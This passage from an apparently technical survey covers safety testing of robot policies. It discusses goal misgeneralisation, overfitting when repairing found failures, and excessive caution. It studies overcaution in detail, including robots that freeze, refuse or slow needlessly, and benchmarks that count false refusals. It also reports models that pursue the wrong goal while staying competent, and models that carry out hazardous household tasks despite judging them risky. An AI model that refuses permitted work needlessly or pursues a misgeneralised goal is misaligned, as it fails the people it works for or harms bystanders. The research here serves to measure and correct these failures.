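Research on goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, deals more directly with rare scenarios. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study it with a simulated mouse rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese. A mouse that has learned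 to go to the corner will ignore cheese anywhere else.

The researchers call a scenario "distinguishing" if a policy can pursue the wrong goal perfectly and still fall more than *C* short of the best return for the right goal. In all other scenarios, pursuing the wrong goal perfectly also gives the best return for the right one. Distinguishing scenarios make up a share α of the scenarios in training and β of those in use. *V* is a policy's average return for the right goal, and training may stop up to ε short of its objective.

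The first theorem concerns training for the highest average return, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the wrong goal perfectly in use and satisfies both

*V*(π, training) ≥ best *V*(training) − ε

*V*(π, use) < best *V*(use) − β*C*

The policy loses nothing in ordinary scenarios and at most 1 in distinguishing ones, so its average loss in training is at most α. Training that stops within ε of the best average therefore can't rule it out. The theorem shows only that this policy would count as good enough, not that training will find it.

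The second theorem concerns minimax regret. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, then for every possible mix of scenarios in use

*V*(π, use) ≥ best *V*(use) − ε

This proof assumes that the policy can tell which scenario it is in. The best policy then has no regret in any scenario, so π's regret is at most ε in every scenario and therefore on average. A policy that pursues the wrong goal has its highest regret in distinguishing scenarios, so a regret-maximising adversary selects them however rarely they occur. The converse also holds, since any policy that stays within ε of the best under every mix of scenarios must meet the minimax-regret condition.

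### Results in the mazes

The experiments used three tasks. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in the second it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Keys were usually scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good habit, but the test mazes had many keys and few chests.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing scenarios in the training distribution from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained with none. They calculated regret both approximately, using the best return so far in each maze as MaxMC does, and exactly, using the best possible return.

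| Training method | Result in distinguishing scenarios |
|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Needed them in about 10% of training for the corner and key tasks, and about 1% for the dish task |
| Robust PLR, estimated regret | Worked at 1% in the corner task, but was the least robust regret method overall |
| ACCEL, estimated regret | Worked at 1% in the corner task, but did worse than domain randomisation in the key task |
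| ACCEL, exact regret | Held up well in all three tasks, even at 1 in 100,000 |
| Lowest-return adversary | Failed in the corner and key tasks, even in ordinary scenarios |

Policies trained with domain randomisation could solve ordinary mazes. In the corner and dish tasks, they navigated competently but pursued the wrong goal, going to the corner or the dish when the cheese was elsewhere. Longer training helped only a little. In the dish task, domain randomisation was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

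As the runaway cart example suggests, the lowest-return adversary failed by choosing mostly unsolvable mazes. In the corner task, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the mazes the adversary stored, compared with about 18% of randomly generated ordinary mazes.

ACCEL failed in the key task because it underestimated regret in mazes with few chests. The mouse seldom achieved a high return in these mazes by chance, so the best return so far, on which the estimate was based, was too low. The adversary therefore selected other mazes, and ACCEL's edits probably worsened the problem by producing more of those other mazes.

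Regret methods also became less reliable as distinguishing scenarios became rarer, because the adversary had fewer to start from. The edits in the main experiments couldn't turn an ordinary scenario into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could do this, ACCEL learned the right goal even if the training distribution contained no distinguishing scenarios. A team training a robot would likewise need edits that can add a person behind a corner where there was no one.

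### The robot that learned to go fast

The same argument applies to caution. At the blind corner with a mirror, the robot can slow down for people and hurry otherwise. A robot that ignores the mirror and always goes fast loses 996 points on 1 pass in 10,000, or 0.1 points per pass on average. It would lose as much by taking a tenth of a second longer on each pass, so training for average return could easily leave the habit in place. In a hospital corridor where someone steps out on 1 pass in 10, a robot with the same habit would lose about 100 points per pass.

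A regret-maximising adversary would show the robot a person on every pass until it learned to use the mirror. If training reduced the robot's largest regret to 1 point, it would lose at most 1 point per pass on average in any mix of the scenarios it had trained for.

The mouse could see the whole maze, so the experiments correspond to the corner with a mirror. Without one, going fast is the best policy at the natural rate, and the guarantee is weaker. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the possible loss rises from ε to ε + *g*, where

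*g* = smallest achievable largest regret − smallest achievable average regret in use

For a robot that must always go fast, always go slowly or always refuse, *g* is 4 − 0.1 = 3.9 in the original corner example, which equals what the robot loses by going slowly at the natural rate. Replacing the unavoidable collision with the stream of carts raises *g* to 58 − 0.1 = 57.9, which allows the robot to refuse to round the corner even where no carts appear.

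The theorems also assume that the reward is right in the rare scenarios. The study used no robots, and robot rewards may not meet that condition. In the reward that Li and colleagues used for walking, the penalty for a collision is a thousandth of the reward for matching the commanded speed perfectly during the same time step. An adversary that maximised regret under that reward would probably select ground where the robot walks at the wrong speed, with little regard to collisions.

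## Overfitting to the failures found

Suppose engineers retrain the fast robot on its collisions at the blind corner, and it then stops in time whenever they replay one. The robot may still have learned only those scenes. It may stop for people but hit trolleys. It may rely on a simulated floor that grips better than the real one, or it may have forgotten how to dock with its charger. Replaying the old collisions can't reveal any of these problems, and each needs a different test.

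### Memorised scenarios

A policy has memorised its training failures if it handles them but still fails in slightly different scenarios of the same kind. Uesato and colleagues built a tester to replay every starting position that made a policy fail during training, most recent first. For one humanoid policy, none of the replays caused a fall, so the tester switched to random sampling. The researchers warn that a policy can learn to handle the particular failures it met in training while others remain.

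Held-out failures can reveal memorisation if they differ enough from the failures used in training. Suppose a search finds 100 failures in which a person appears between 0.35 m and 1.35 m ahead of the robot, and the engineers hold out 20 at random. Most of the 20 will be within a centimetre of a training failure, so a policy that had memorised the training scenes would probably pass. The engineers would learn more by holding out every failure between 0.8 m and 1 m.

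A low score on held-out failures does not prove memorisation, because the policy may do just as badly on the failures it trained on. The models Xie and colleagues fine-tuned, for example, also failed most of their training scenes.

### Repairing only one type of failure

A policy can handle new examples of one type of failure and stay weak to others, as with the walking robot that learned to resist pushes from only one side. Srikanth and colleagues found this with reworded instructions. They repeatedly fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on four-fifths of the wordings from their search and tested it on the rest. It succeeded 87% of the time on average, so it had not simply memorised the training wordings. But fine-tuning raised success on wordings from an earlier search method only from 66.2% to 66.9%, and lowered success on plain rephrasings from 90.3% to 84.7%.

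Researchers can test for the same problem in reinforcement learning by swapping adversaries. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, trained simulated robots against an adversary that altered their joint commands. They tested each policy against adversaries from other training runs, which had the same limits but different random seeds. Policies trained against a single adversary did well against their own and very badly against the others. The usual training score didn't reveal this weakness because it comes from a policy's own adversary.

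The team explains this with a robot walking east in a crosswind. If the adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north. It may then stumble when the wind stops or comes from the south. With several adversaries, if the robot leans against one, another can push it from the other side, so it has to learn a gait that copes with both.

Policies trained against three adversaries, with one chosen at random for each episode, also did well against adversaries from other training runs. Those adversaries could have been weaker, since each had less training, so the team also tested the policies with altered friction on different parts of the robot's body. A one-legged hopping robot scored 472 on average without adversarial training, 913 with one adversary and 1,598 with three. Using more than three did not raise the score. Domain randomisation over friction and mass scored slightly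 higher, at 1,636, but on another robot it scored well below every other method.

### Repairs that work only in the simulator

A search for failures also finds errors in the simulator, because an error that makes the robot fall counts as a failure. Retraining may then teach the policy to compensate for something that doesn't happen in reality. Running the same failures in a second simulator can expose these errors.

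In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) searched for roads on which a lane-keeping system would let the car leave its lane. They used three systems and three simulators, and called a failure valid if it also occurred in the other simulators. On one 70 m road with three bends, the car stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two. On average, only 47% of the failures found with a single simulator were valid. About half the failures in a training set built with one simulator could therefore be specific to that simulator.

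The MultiSim method runs every road in two simulators and favours roads that score as dangerous in both. This raised the average share of valid failures to 70%, but the share depended heavily on which simulators were paired. With BeamNG and Donkey, it also varied by driving system, reaching 99% for one and only 25% for another.

Adding randomness to the search may also help. Dawson and colleagues suggest that the noise in their sampler keeps it away from narrow failures that exist only because of a quirk in the simulator.

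### Lost skills

New training can also erase what a policy could already do. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took a VLA model trained on 117 simulated tasks and fine-tuned it on one new task at a time, with about 45 demonstrations each. They tested it on the new task as demonstrated, on the same task with moved objects and different backgrounds, and on 20 of the original tasks.

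As training went on, the model became steadily worse at the original tasks. With enough training, it even got worse at the new task under the demonstrated conditions, probably because it could not recover from small mistakes that the demonstrations didn't contain. It also did much worse when the researchers varied the scene. Testing only the new task under the demonstrated conditions would not have revealed the lost skills or the poor performance on variations.

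Their remedy is to average the model's parameters from before and after fine-tuning:

merged parameters = (1 − α) × original parameters + α × fine-tuned parameters

On real robot arms, the merged models' success rate in new conditions was about 40% higher on average than that of the best earlier methods. The researchers chose α using one altered scene and tested the result on others, so α was not fitted to the test scenes. Merging may be less suitable for repairing a dangerous habit, because it moves the policy back towards the version that had it. Engineers should repeat the failure tests on the merged policy.

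Another way to limit the damage is to change very few parameters. *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models* (2026) examined 73,728 neurons in a VLA model and found six that were almost never active on the tasks checked. It rewired two of these to apply a correction in situations linked to a particular failure. The first three attempts either barely changed the robot's actions or caused new misses. The fourth raised success from 56.5% to 70.5% on 200 new scenes. Using almost inactive neurons should leave other skills mostly intact, but engineers would still need to test those skills.

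### Q-DEG

The most direct test of overfitting in VLA models is an October 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues. They retrained each model on failures from several searches and tested every version on held-out failures from all of them. Their own method, Q-DEG, is a quality-diversity search over the scenes of ten simulated pick-and-place tasks. It keeps the instruction the same and varies 25 numbers that set the positions of five objects, the camera's position and angle, the light's position, and the colours of the background and reflections.

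Each round of the search works as follows:

1. CMA-ES proposes eight scenes. If a scene no longer fits the instruction, a solver repairs it with the smallest possible change. For "pick up bowl next to plate", it moves the bowl and plate close enough together.
2. The model attempts the task four times in each scene. The score is the share of failed runs, but it counts as zero if all four fail.
3. The program records the activations in the model's last layer before its action output at the start of each run. It averages them over the four runs and compresses them to two numbers, which place the scene in one of 10,000 cells.
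4. CMA-ES receives the score minus the cell's threshold, with a further deduction for any repair, and moves its search towards scenes with higher values.
5. If the score is above the threshold, the threshold rises by a tenth of the difference.

The thresholds push the search towards new kinds of scene. Suppose every scene in a cell has a score of 0.75. The first has a value of 0.75. After ten such scenes the threshold has risen to 0.49, so the next has a value of only 0.26, and a scene with a score of 0.5 in an empty cell has a higher value. When no new scene has a positive value, the search restarts from the scene with the highest failure rate in another cell.

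Excluding scenes where the model fails every run ensures that it has at least one success to copy. But if the model succeeds in 10% of runs in a scene, there is a 66% chance that all four runs fail and the scene is excluded. Like selection by learnability, the method can therefore only reinforce caution that the model already shows sometimes.

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on the shortest successful run from each remaining scene that had caused failures. They used only one run per scene because different solutions to the same scene can conflict. They also added 10% of the original training data for the ordinary tasks to limit forgetting. For comparison, they trained other copies in the same way on scenes from two simpler searches, one that varied the ordinary scenes at random and one that used CMA-ES only to maximise failures.

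Every search had the same number of runs, and the researchers held out a fifth of the failure scenes each one found. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Tested on | Before repair | Trained on random scenes | Trained on CMA-ES scenes | Trained on Q-DEG scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | Ordinary tasks | 96.8 | 68.6 | 82.6 | 89.6 |
| | Random failures | 29.2 | 39.4 | 37.8 | 48.7 |
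| | CMA-ES failures | 27.9 | 38.5 | 24.8 | 29.8 |
| | Q-DEG failures | 54.8 | 51.3 | 36.9 | 56.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Ordinary tasks | 96.2 | 94.8 | 86.7 | 93.8 |
| | Random failures | 56.3 | 82.3 | 68.8 | 78.1 |
| | CMA-ES failures | 45.8 | 52.5 | 48.3 | 75.8 |
| | Q-DEG failures | 47.2 | 50.8 | 55.6 | 69.1 |
| π0.5 | Ordinary tasks | 98.4 | 85.6 | 93.6 | 95.6 |
| | Random failures | 77.4 | 78.0 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
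| | CMA-ES failures | 55.0 | 49.4 | 69.2 | 58.0 |
| | Q-DEG failures | 38.0 | 61.8 | 70.5 | 81.8 |

Training π0-FAST on CMA-ES failures lowered its success even on held-out failures from the same search, from 27.9% to 24.8%. That drop could be due to chance, since a search of 3,200 runs covers only 800 scenes, and a held-out fifth is at most 160. But the training clearly didn't fix the failures it targeted, and it lowered success on ordinary tasks from 96.8% to 82.6%, raising the number of failures in 500 trials from about 16 to 87.

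The results for OpenVLA-OFT suggest that narrow training data was the problem. Training on CMA-ES failures raised success on held-out CMA-ES failures by only 2.5 points, while training on Q-DEG's more varied scenes raised it by 30 points. The larger gain shows that the CMA-ES scenes were solvable.

Training with Q-DEG helped π0.5 most, raising its success on held-out Q-DEG failures from 38.0% to 81.8%. Its success on CMA-ES failures rose only from 55.0% to 58.0%, so Q-DEG's varied search had missed many of the failures that the simpler CMA-ES search found. Q-DEG barely helped π0-FAST, even on Q-DEG failures. Training π0-FAST on random scenes helped most on CMA-ES failures, but it lowered success on ordinary tasks by 28 points.

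All nine models did worse on ordinary tasks after retraining. π0.5 trained on Q-DEG scenes scored highest, at 95.6%, but its failure rate still nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.4%.

For a strong model, a wider range of random scenes may provide much of the benefit. When Zhao and colleagues drew the 25 numbers evenly from their full ranges, π0-FAST had no scenes with both successes and failures, so it had nothing to train on. π0.5 had about 179 such scenes. After training on its successes in them, it averaged 75.7% over the four tests, compared with 80.9% for Q-DEG and 68.7% for random scenes close to the ordinary ones. On CMA-ES failures it scored 60.2%, slightly better than Q-DEG.

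The researchers also tried π0.5 on a real arm that had to put its gripper around the rim of the correct bowl. They gave the unrepaired model the same amount of extra training, then ran each version 20 times on each of two tasks. Each version trained without Q-DEG often moved to the same wrong place from run to run. On one task, the unrepaired model tended to end up to the upper right of the bowl, and the version trained on CMA-ES failures to the lower right. The researchers interpret this as overfitting to positions in the training scenes. The Q-DEG version reached the bowl more consistently, but 20 trials are too few to reliably distinguish a 50% success rate from a 75% one.

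All the failures in the table came from searches against the original models. Nobody searched the retrained models for new weaknesses, so the table could miss failures that retraining created.

### How to test a repair

A sound test for overfitting holds out whole families of failures, which engineers define before retraining. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) shows how a program can group failures from a robot's logs without predefined categories. For an indoor navigation robot, the program linked failures to conditions such as featureless walls and thin objects. Extra training data from the high-risk areas cut the failure rate from 46% to 18%, while the same amount of data collected evenly cut it to 34%. For this robot, engineers could test for overfitting by training on the failures near featureless walls and testing on those near thin objects.

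Engineers should also rerun the old policy on the held-out failures. Some scenes enter the set because of an unlucky run, and these will seem to improve even if the policy hasn't changed. If the new policy does better than the old one on a held-out family, the repair works beyond the failures used in training. But the result applies only to that family, and doesn't show how the policy handles types of failure that no search has found. Once the engineers train on the held-out family, they need another one for the next test.

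The next step is to search again against the retrained policy, using a new adversary and several random starting points. In *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), adversarial training almost halved the number of times attackers achieved their goals, but newly trained adversaries could still exploit the policies it had failed to make robust. Engineers therefore need to attack the exact policy they plan to use, because a good average over several training runs can hide a weak policy.

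If a search finds no failures in the new policy, the policy may be sound or the search may be weak. Running the same search on the old policy helps to tell which, because a search that can't find the old policy's known failures provides little evidence about the new policy. Even a strong search covers only the disturbances it can vary. Estimating the failure rate still requires random or importance-weighted testing.

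Before retraining, engineers can rerun the failures in a second simulator and set aside those that occur in only one. Afterwards, they can check that the repair works in both. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) compares two industrial driving simulators, one focused on physics and the other on sensors. It argues that a system whose performance doesn't carry over to another simulator is unlikely to do better in the real world. It also suggests using danger scores that depend as little as possible on parts that differ between simulators, such as sensor models.

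Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence if they share flaws. Udacity and Donkey, two of the simulators that Sorokin and colleagues used, are both built with Unity and treat vehicles as rigid bodies. Rerunning known failures in a second simulator also can't reveal failures that the first one missed. *SimFusion* (2026) considers such misses more serious than false failures, which mainly waste effort. Both simulators may omit a loose cable or a lost data packet, two examples that Dawson and colleagues give of failures their method can't predict. Trials on the real robot can expose some of these, but 20 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

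Engineers should keep the old failures as regression tests and run them after every change, along with tests of ordinary tasks and any other skills the robot needs. Sagar and colleagues suggest automating such tests as policies evolve. Regression tests can show that an old failure has returned or that the robot has lost a skill, but not that the policy is safe in new scenarios. They are also weaker evidence once their scenes enter the training data, because the policy may have memorised them.

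The pass mark needs to allow for chance. Suppose there are 200 old scenes, and a well-repaired policy still has a 2% chance of failing in each. If each scene is run once, there is a 98% chance of at least one failure, so requiring every scene to pass would reject almost every good repair. Allowing a few failures anywhere in the set would avoid this, but could hide the return of one serious failure. It is better to repeat each failed scene many times with both the old and new policies, and reject the repair if the new policy clearly fails more often.

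## Excessive caution and how caution is measured

A robot can pass every regression test built from old collisions by never moving. Training on hazards can push a policy toward this behavior. If every corner in the retraining data has a person behind it, the robot learns to slow at every corner. Because neural networks tend to respond alike to similar inputs, it may also start to slow at open doorways and in empty corridors. Only ordinary scenes, where slowing loses time and prevents no collisions, counteract this, which is why Shi and colleagues kept adversarial runs to 5%. The training objective can also cause excessive caution, as when minimax regret selects a robot that never rounds the corner.

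The collision rate doesn't reveal the problem, because it falls whether the robot has learned which corners are dangerous or has simply stopped moving.

### A robot that must never drive into an obstacle

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, measured how a strict safety requirement affected a real robot. The four-wheeled robot follows a person from about a metre away. One neural network reads hand gestures from a camera to switch following on and off. A second uses laser-scanner readings to choose one of seven movements, such as "forward" or "stay". After ordinary training, certain laser readings made the second network choose "forward" even with a large object 10 cm ahead.

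To remove the flaw, the researchers defined safety domains, which are sets of readings where the robot must not drive forward. Training then minimises

average error on recorded examples + λ × average over safety domains of the worst error in each domain

An upper bound on the worst error makes this a guarantee. At safety level 1, a domain covers only scenes where three neighbouring laser beams detect something within 20 cm. At level 2, one beam is enough. Level 3 also covers scenes with more open space around that beam.

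| Training | Accuracy on validation recordings | Real scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The robot with the dangerous flaw was the only one to complete every scenario. The robots at levels 1 and 2 failed only when they had to drive forward, for example along a narrow hallway or around boxes.

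Lechner and colleagues explain the pattern with three kinds of error. A transient error affects a single input, while the network gets all the nearby inputs right. A systematic error affects every input. A conditional error affects one region of inputs, where the average error is above a threshold but stays below it elsewhere.

Their theorem says that safety training tends to cause conditional errors. Training continues until the worst error in every safety domain is at most δ. If the task is hard enough that the overall training error stays above δ, then

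average error inside the safety domains ≤ δ ≤ average error outside them

If we also assume that distant inputs don't affect one another and that retraining alone adds no errors, then the errors that safety training adds lie near the edges of the domains. For this robot, the edges are scenes where something is close but the way forward is open. The comparison with ordinary training is the evidence that safety training made the network worse in either region. The inequality doesn't prove this, because it only compares two regions of the same network.

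The gesture network instead had to give the same answer when an attacker changed every pixel slightly. With brightness changes of up to 1 step out of 256, it misread two gestures over seven scenarios, the same number as after ordinary training. With changes of up to 2 steps, which people can't see, it misread 18. The researchers class these errors as transient because they were spread across the scenarios.

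### The reassessment

Three members of the team and a new co-author tested 456 models in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) to see whether newer techniques, such as larger networks and vision transformers, had removed the loss of ordinary accuracy. They concluded that this loss still outweighed the improvements in robustness by an order of magnitude.

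In simulated driving, no model trained against strong pixel attacks could keep the car safely on the road, even in the seasons it had trained on. Most models with ordinary training completed all 200 runs in those seasons without a crash. For the following robot, a network with 16 times as many parameters reached 78.7% accuracy at safety level 1, compared with 85.2% for a network of the same size without the safety requirement. The earlier robot tests suggested that acceptable behaviour needs more than 80% accuracy.

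The gesture results are more encouraging than the overall conclusion. The largest vision transformer, trained with strong attacks and a newer technique that also disturbs the network's parameters, scored 88.9% on new images and 89.7% on attacked validation images. The best model with ordinary training scored 94.1% on new images and 0.8% on attacked validation images. If attacks are likely, that much resistance could be worth losing about 5 points of accuracy on new images.

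Training with pixel attacks or provable limits is stricter than most of the failure training covered so far. Later results on physical disturbances are mixed. Shi and colleagues' robot walked almost as well after retraining as before, but all nine of Zhao and colleagues' retrained models did worse on ordinary tasks.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

Excessive caution is an older problem in robots that plan their paths explicitly. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, called it the "freezing robot" problem. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

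Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that perfect predictions of where people will walk would not solve a robot's excessive caution. If the robot treats people's paths as fixed, each additional person leaves it less floor, so its best path gets worse. Two people walking shoulder to shoulder can block a corridor, although they would move apart for someone coming the other way. Uncertainty also appears to be a cause, because each person's possible positions spread out over time and soon cover the whole floor.

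The proposed remedy is to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together:

*P*(all paths) ∝ product of the separate path probabilities × product over pairs and times of (1 − α × exp(−*d*² / 2*h*²))

where *d* is the distance between two members of the crowd, *h* sets how much space they keep, and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α = 0.99 and *h* = 0.5 m, the last factor is 0.01 at zero distance, 0.40 at half a metre and 0.87 at one metre. The robot finds the most probable set of paths, takes the first step of its own, and repeats the calculation. If a person doesn't make room, new observations outweigh the expectation that they will, and the robot goes around them.

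Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, with 488 completed runs. A run counted as unsafe if an operator had to stop the robot because it was within a metre of someone and neither was managing to avoid the other. The planner that predicted each person's movement separately was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 runs for the best joint planner.

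Freezing therefore made the robot less safe as well as slower. The separate planner found no path through the crowd and tried to move slowly along the walls, where it couldn't steer precisely enough. A third planner moved only straight ahead, at a speed chosen to always be safe. It had no unsafe runs and would have been the best of the three judged by collisions alone, but it stopped making progress above 0.55 people per square metre.

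Overcaution also occurs at much lower densities. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) gives the example of a robot and a pedestrian who meet at a door wide enough for both. The robot underestimates how far the person will move over, so it dodges unnecessarily.

A robot can't rely on people to make room for it at a blind corner, because they can't see it coming. *L2B* (2020) gives the robot a way to address pedestrians and clear a path. A chime before the corner might work similarly, and would take less time than slowing down.

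### Caution in unfamiliar situations

Ideally, a robot would be cautious only when it has a reason to be, including in situations that nobody has labelled dangerous. Mohammedalamen and colleagues tried to achieve this in the experiment with handwritten digits and a help action. They trained 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards from the same digits. The networks' predictions are similar for familiar images but can differ for new ones.

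The method, called *k*-of-*N*, repeatedly draws *N* of these networks and improves the policy for the *k* that predict the lowest reward for it. This is close to optimising CVaR over the networks' predictions. Suppose three networks predict rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 for calling a picture of a shirt a "3", and all predict 0.25 for asking for help. Guessing has the higher average reward (0.53), but asking for help is better under the worst prediction.

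The most cautious version used the worst of 20 networks. When it handled one image at a time, it asked for help on 89% of clothing pictures and 68% of letters, but only 2% of new digits. The letters it classified without help included ones that resemble digits, such as "o" and "s". The low rate on digits matters as much as the high rate on clothing, because a program that always asked for help would score 100% on both.

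In another task, asking for help earned a small reward when a signal showed that help was available and a large penalty when it wasn't. The cautious versions asked often when help was available. When it wasn't, they never asked and chose answers with smaller possible losses instead. However, the networks needed enough ordinary experience to become cautious. With only 1% of the training digits, they had not learned that asking for available help always earns about the same reward, and optimising for the worst predictions did not make them cautious.

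The last task was driving on a small grid. In training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road, and hitting one was penalised. When obstacles then appeared on the road, ordinary policies almost always drove at full speed. The more cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, and at lower speeds. Some networks had generalised from collisions in the ditch to collisions on the road.

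The method needs exact knowledge of how the world responds to actions, and it calculates a policy for every state separately. For both reasons, it can't yet be used on most real robots.

### The blind corner with and without a wall

The basic way to measure caution, as with the digits and clothing, is to test the robot both where caution is useful and where it isn't. A matched pair makes this precise with two scenes that differ only in the hazard.

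In the first scene at the blind corner, a solid wall hides the side corridor. In the second, the wall is gone and the robot can see that the corridor is empty. The next table compares four policies, using the earlier speeds and the rate of one person in 10,000 passes.

| Policy | Time with wall | Time without wall | Collisions per 10,000 passes with wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 2 s | 2 s | 1 |
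| Slow only at the wall | 6 s | 2 s | 0 |
| Always slow | 6 s | 6 s | 0 |
| Refuses | 60 s | 60 s | 0 |

The last three policies have the same collision rate, but only one of them responds to the wall.

The scenes in a pair must differ in something the robot can sense. If one scene has a person hidden behind a wall and the other has an empty corridor behind the same wall, the two scenes look identical when the robot chooses its speed. A tester would then count justified slowing as needless whenever nobody was there.

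The rate of needless stops is the share of hazard-free runs in which the robot stops, or slows by more than a stated amount compared with a competent reference policy. This rate is much easier to measure than the rate of rare collisions. If the robot completes 300 hazard-free runs without a needless stop, the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, by the 3/*N* rule.

Time lost per harm avoided shows what the caution costs:

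time lost per collision avoided = total extra time / collisions prevented

A robot that slows only at corners with a wall loses 4 seconds each time and avoids one collision per 10,000 of these passes, so it loses about 11 hours per collision avoided. If one corner in five has a wall, a robot that slows at every corner loses about 56 hours per collision avoided, and one that refuses at every corner loses about 800 hours. If a person stepped out on one pass in 2,000, the robot that slows only at walls would lose about 2 hours per collision avoided.

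A curve of safety against progress shows whether a robot is slower than it needs to be. For a person who appears 0.6 m ahead, some points on the curve are:

| Approach speed | Time to the corner | Gap left after stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 2.0 s | collision |
| 1.07 m/s | 2.8 s | less than 1 cm |
| 0.69 m/s | 4.3 s | 0.30 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 6.0 s | 0.42 m |

In this scenario, slowing from 0.69 to 0.5 m/s adds 1.7 seconds without preventing a breach of the 0.3 m rule, although slowing down would help if the person appeared closer. Some planners have a setting that adjusts this kind of trade-off between efficiency and safety. For example, *CollisionSplatting* (Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues, 2026) reports path length and closest distance to obstacles for several levels of conservatism.

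A robot can have fewer collisions by being more cautious, which slows it down, or by having better brakes or steering, which need not. To interpret a fall in collisions after retraining, a tester can give the old policy a speed limit that makes it as slow as the new one. If the old policy then has just as few collisions, retraining achieved no more than the speed limit would have.

### Benchmarks with hazardous and harmless scenes

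*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests VLA models on matched pairs of tasks. A "safe twin" might ask the robot to put a power bank on a tray, and its "unsafe twin" to put it on a cooktop. The movements are much the same, so a model that completes the first task but not the second has probably recognised the danger. For each run, the researchers record whether the robot approaches the object, reaches a nearly irreversible point, and finishes the task, so a robot that carries out the dangerous movement but drops the object at the end doesn't count as careful.

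When four models were trained only on safe tasks, their success rates rose on both those tasks and their unsafe twins. In one pouring task, where the unsafe twin involves electronics, π0's success rate rose from 0% to 24% on the safe version and from 0% to 18% on the unsafe one. Adding examples of refusal did not reliably teach the models judgement. When the twins looked or sounded alike, the models relied on surface patterns.

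*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang et al., 2026) tests both VLA models and general vision-language models that control a robot through simple commands. Its benchmark has 91 hazardous household scenes and 12 harmless ones with similar actions, where a refusal counts as a false refusal. Ten of the twelve general models judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions risky when they were only asked about the risk, but only two models refused in more than 70% of runs when they controlled the robot. For example, GPT-6 Astra judged that closing a microwave door near a cat was risky. When it controlled the robot, it planned to avoid the cat but still hit it.

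The VLA models almost never refused. They caused little harm only because they could rarely do the tasks, so without harmless scenes in the test, the weakest models would have looked the safest. Further training on harmless scenes raised both their success and the harm they caused.

The benchmark measures needless refusal less precisely than harm. Each general model has 364 hazardous runs but only 36 harmless ones, so a model that refused none of the harmless tasks could still have a true refusal rate of about 8% on such tasks. The hazardous tasks also have no safe way to finish, so refusing is the only correct response. Neither benchmark scores how long a robot takes, so neither can distinguish a robot that slows only at blind corners from one that slows everywhere.
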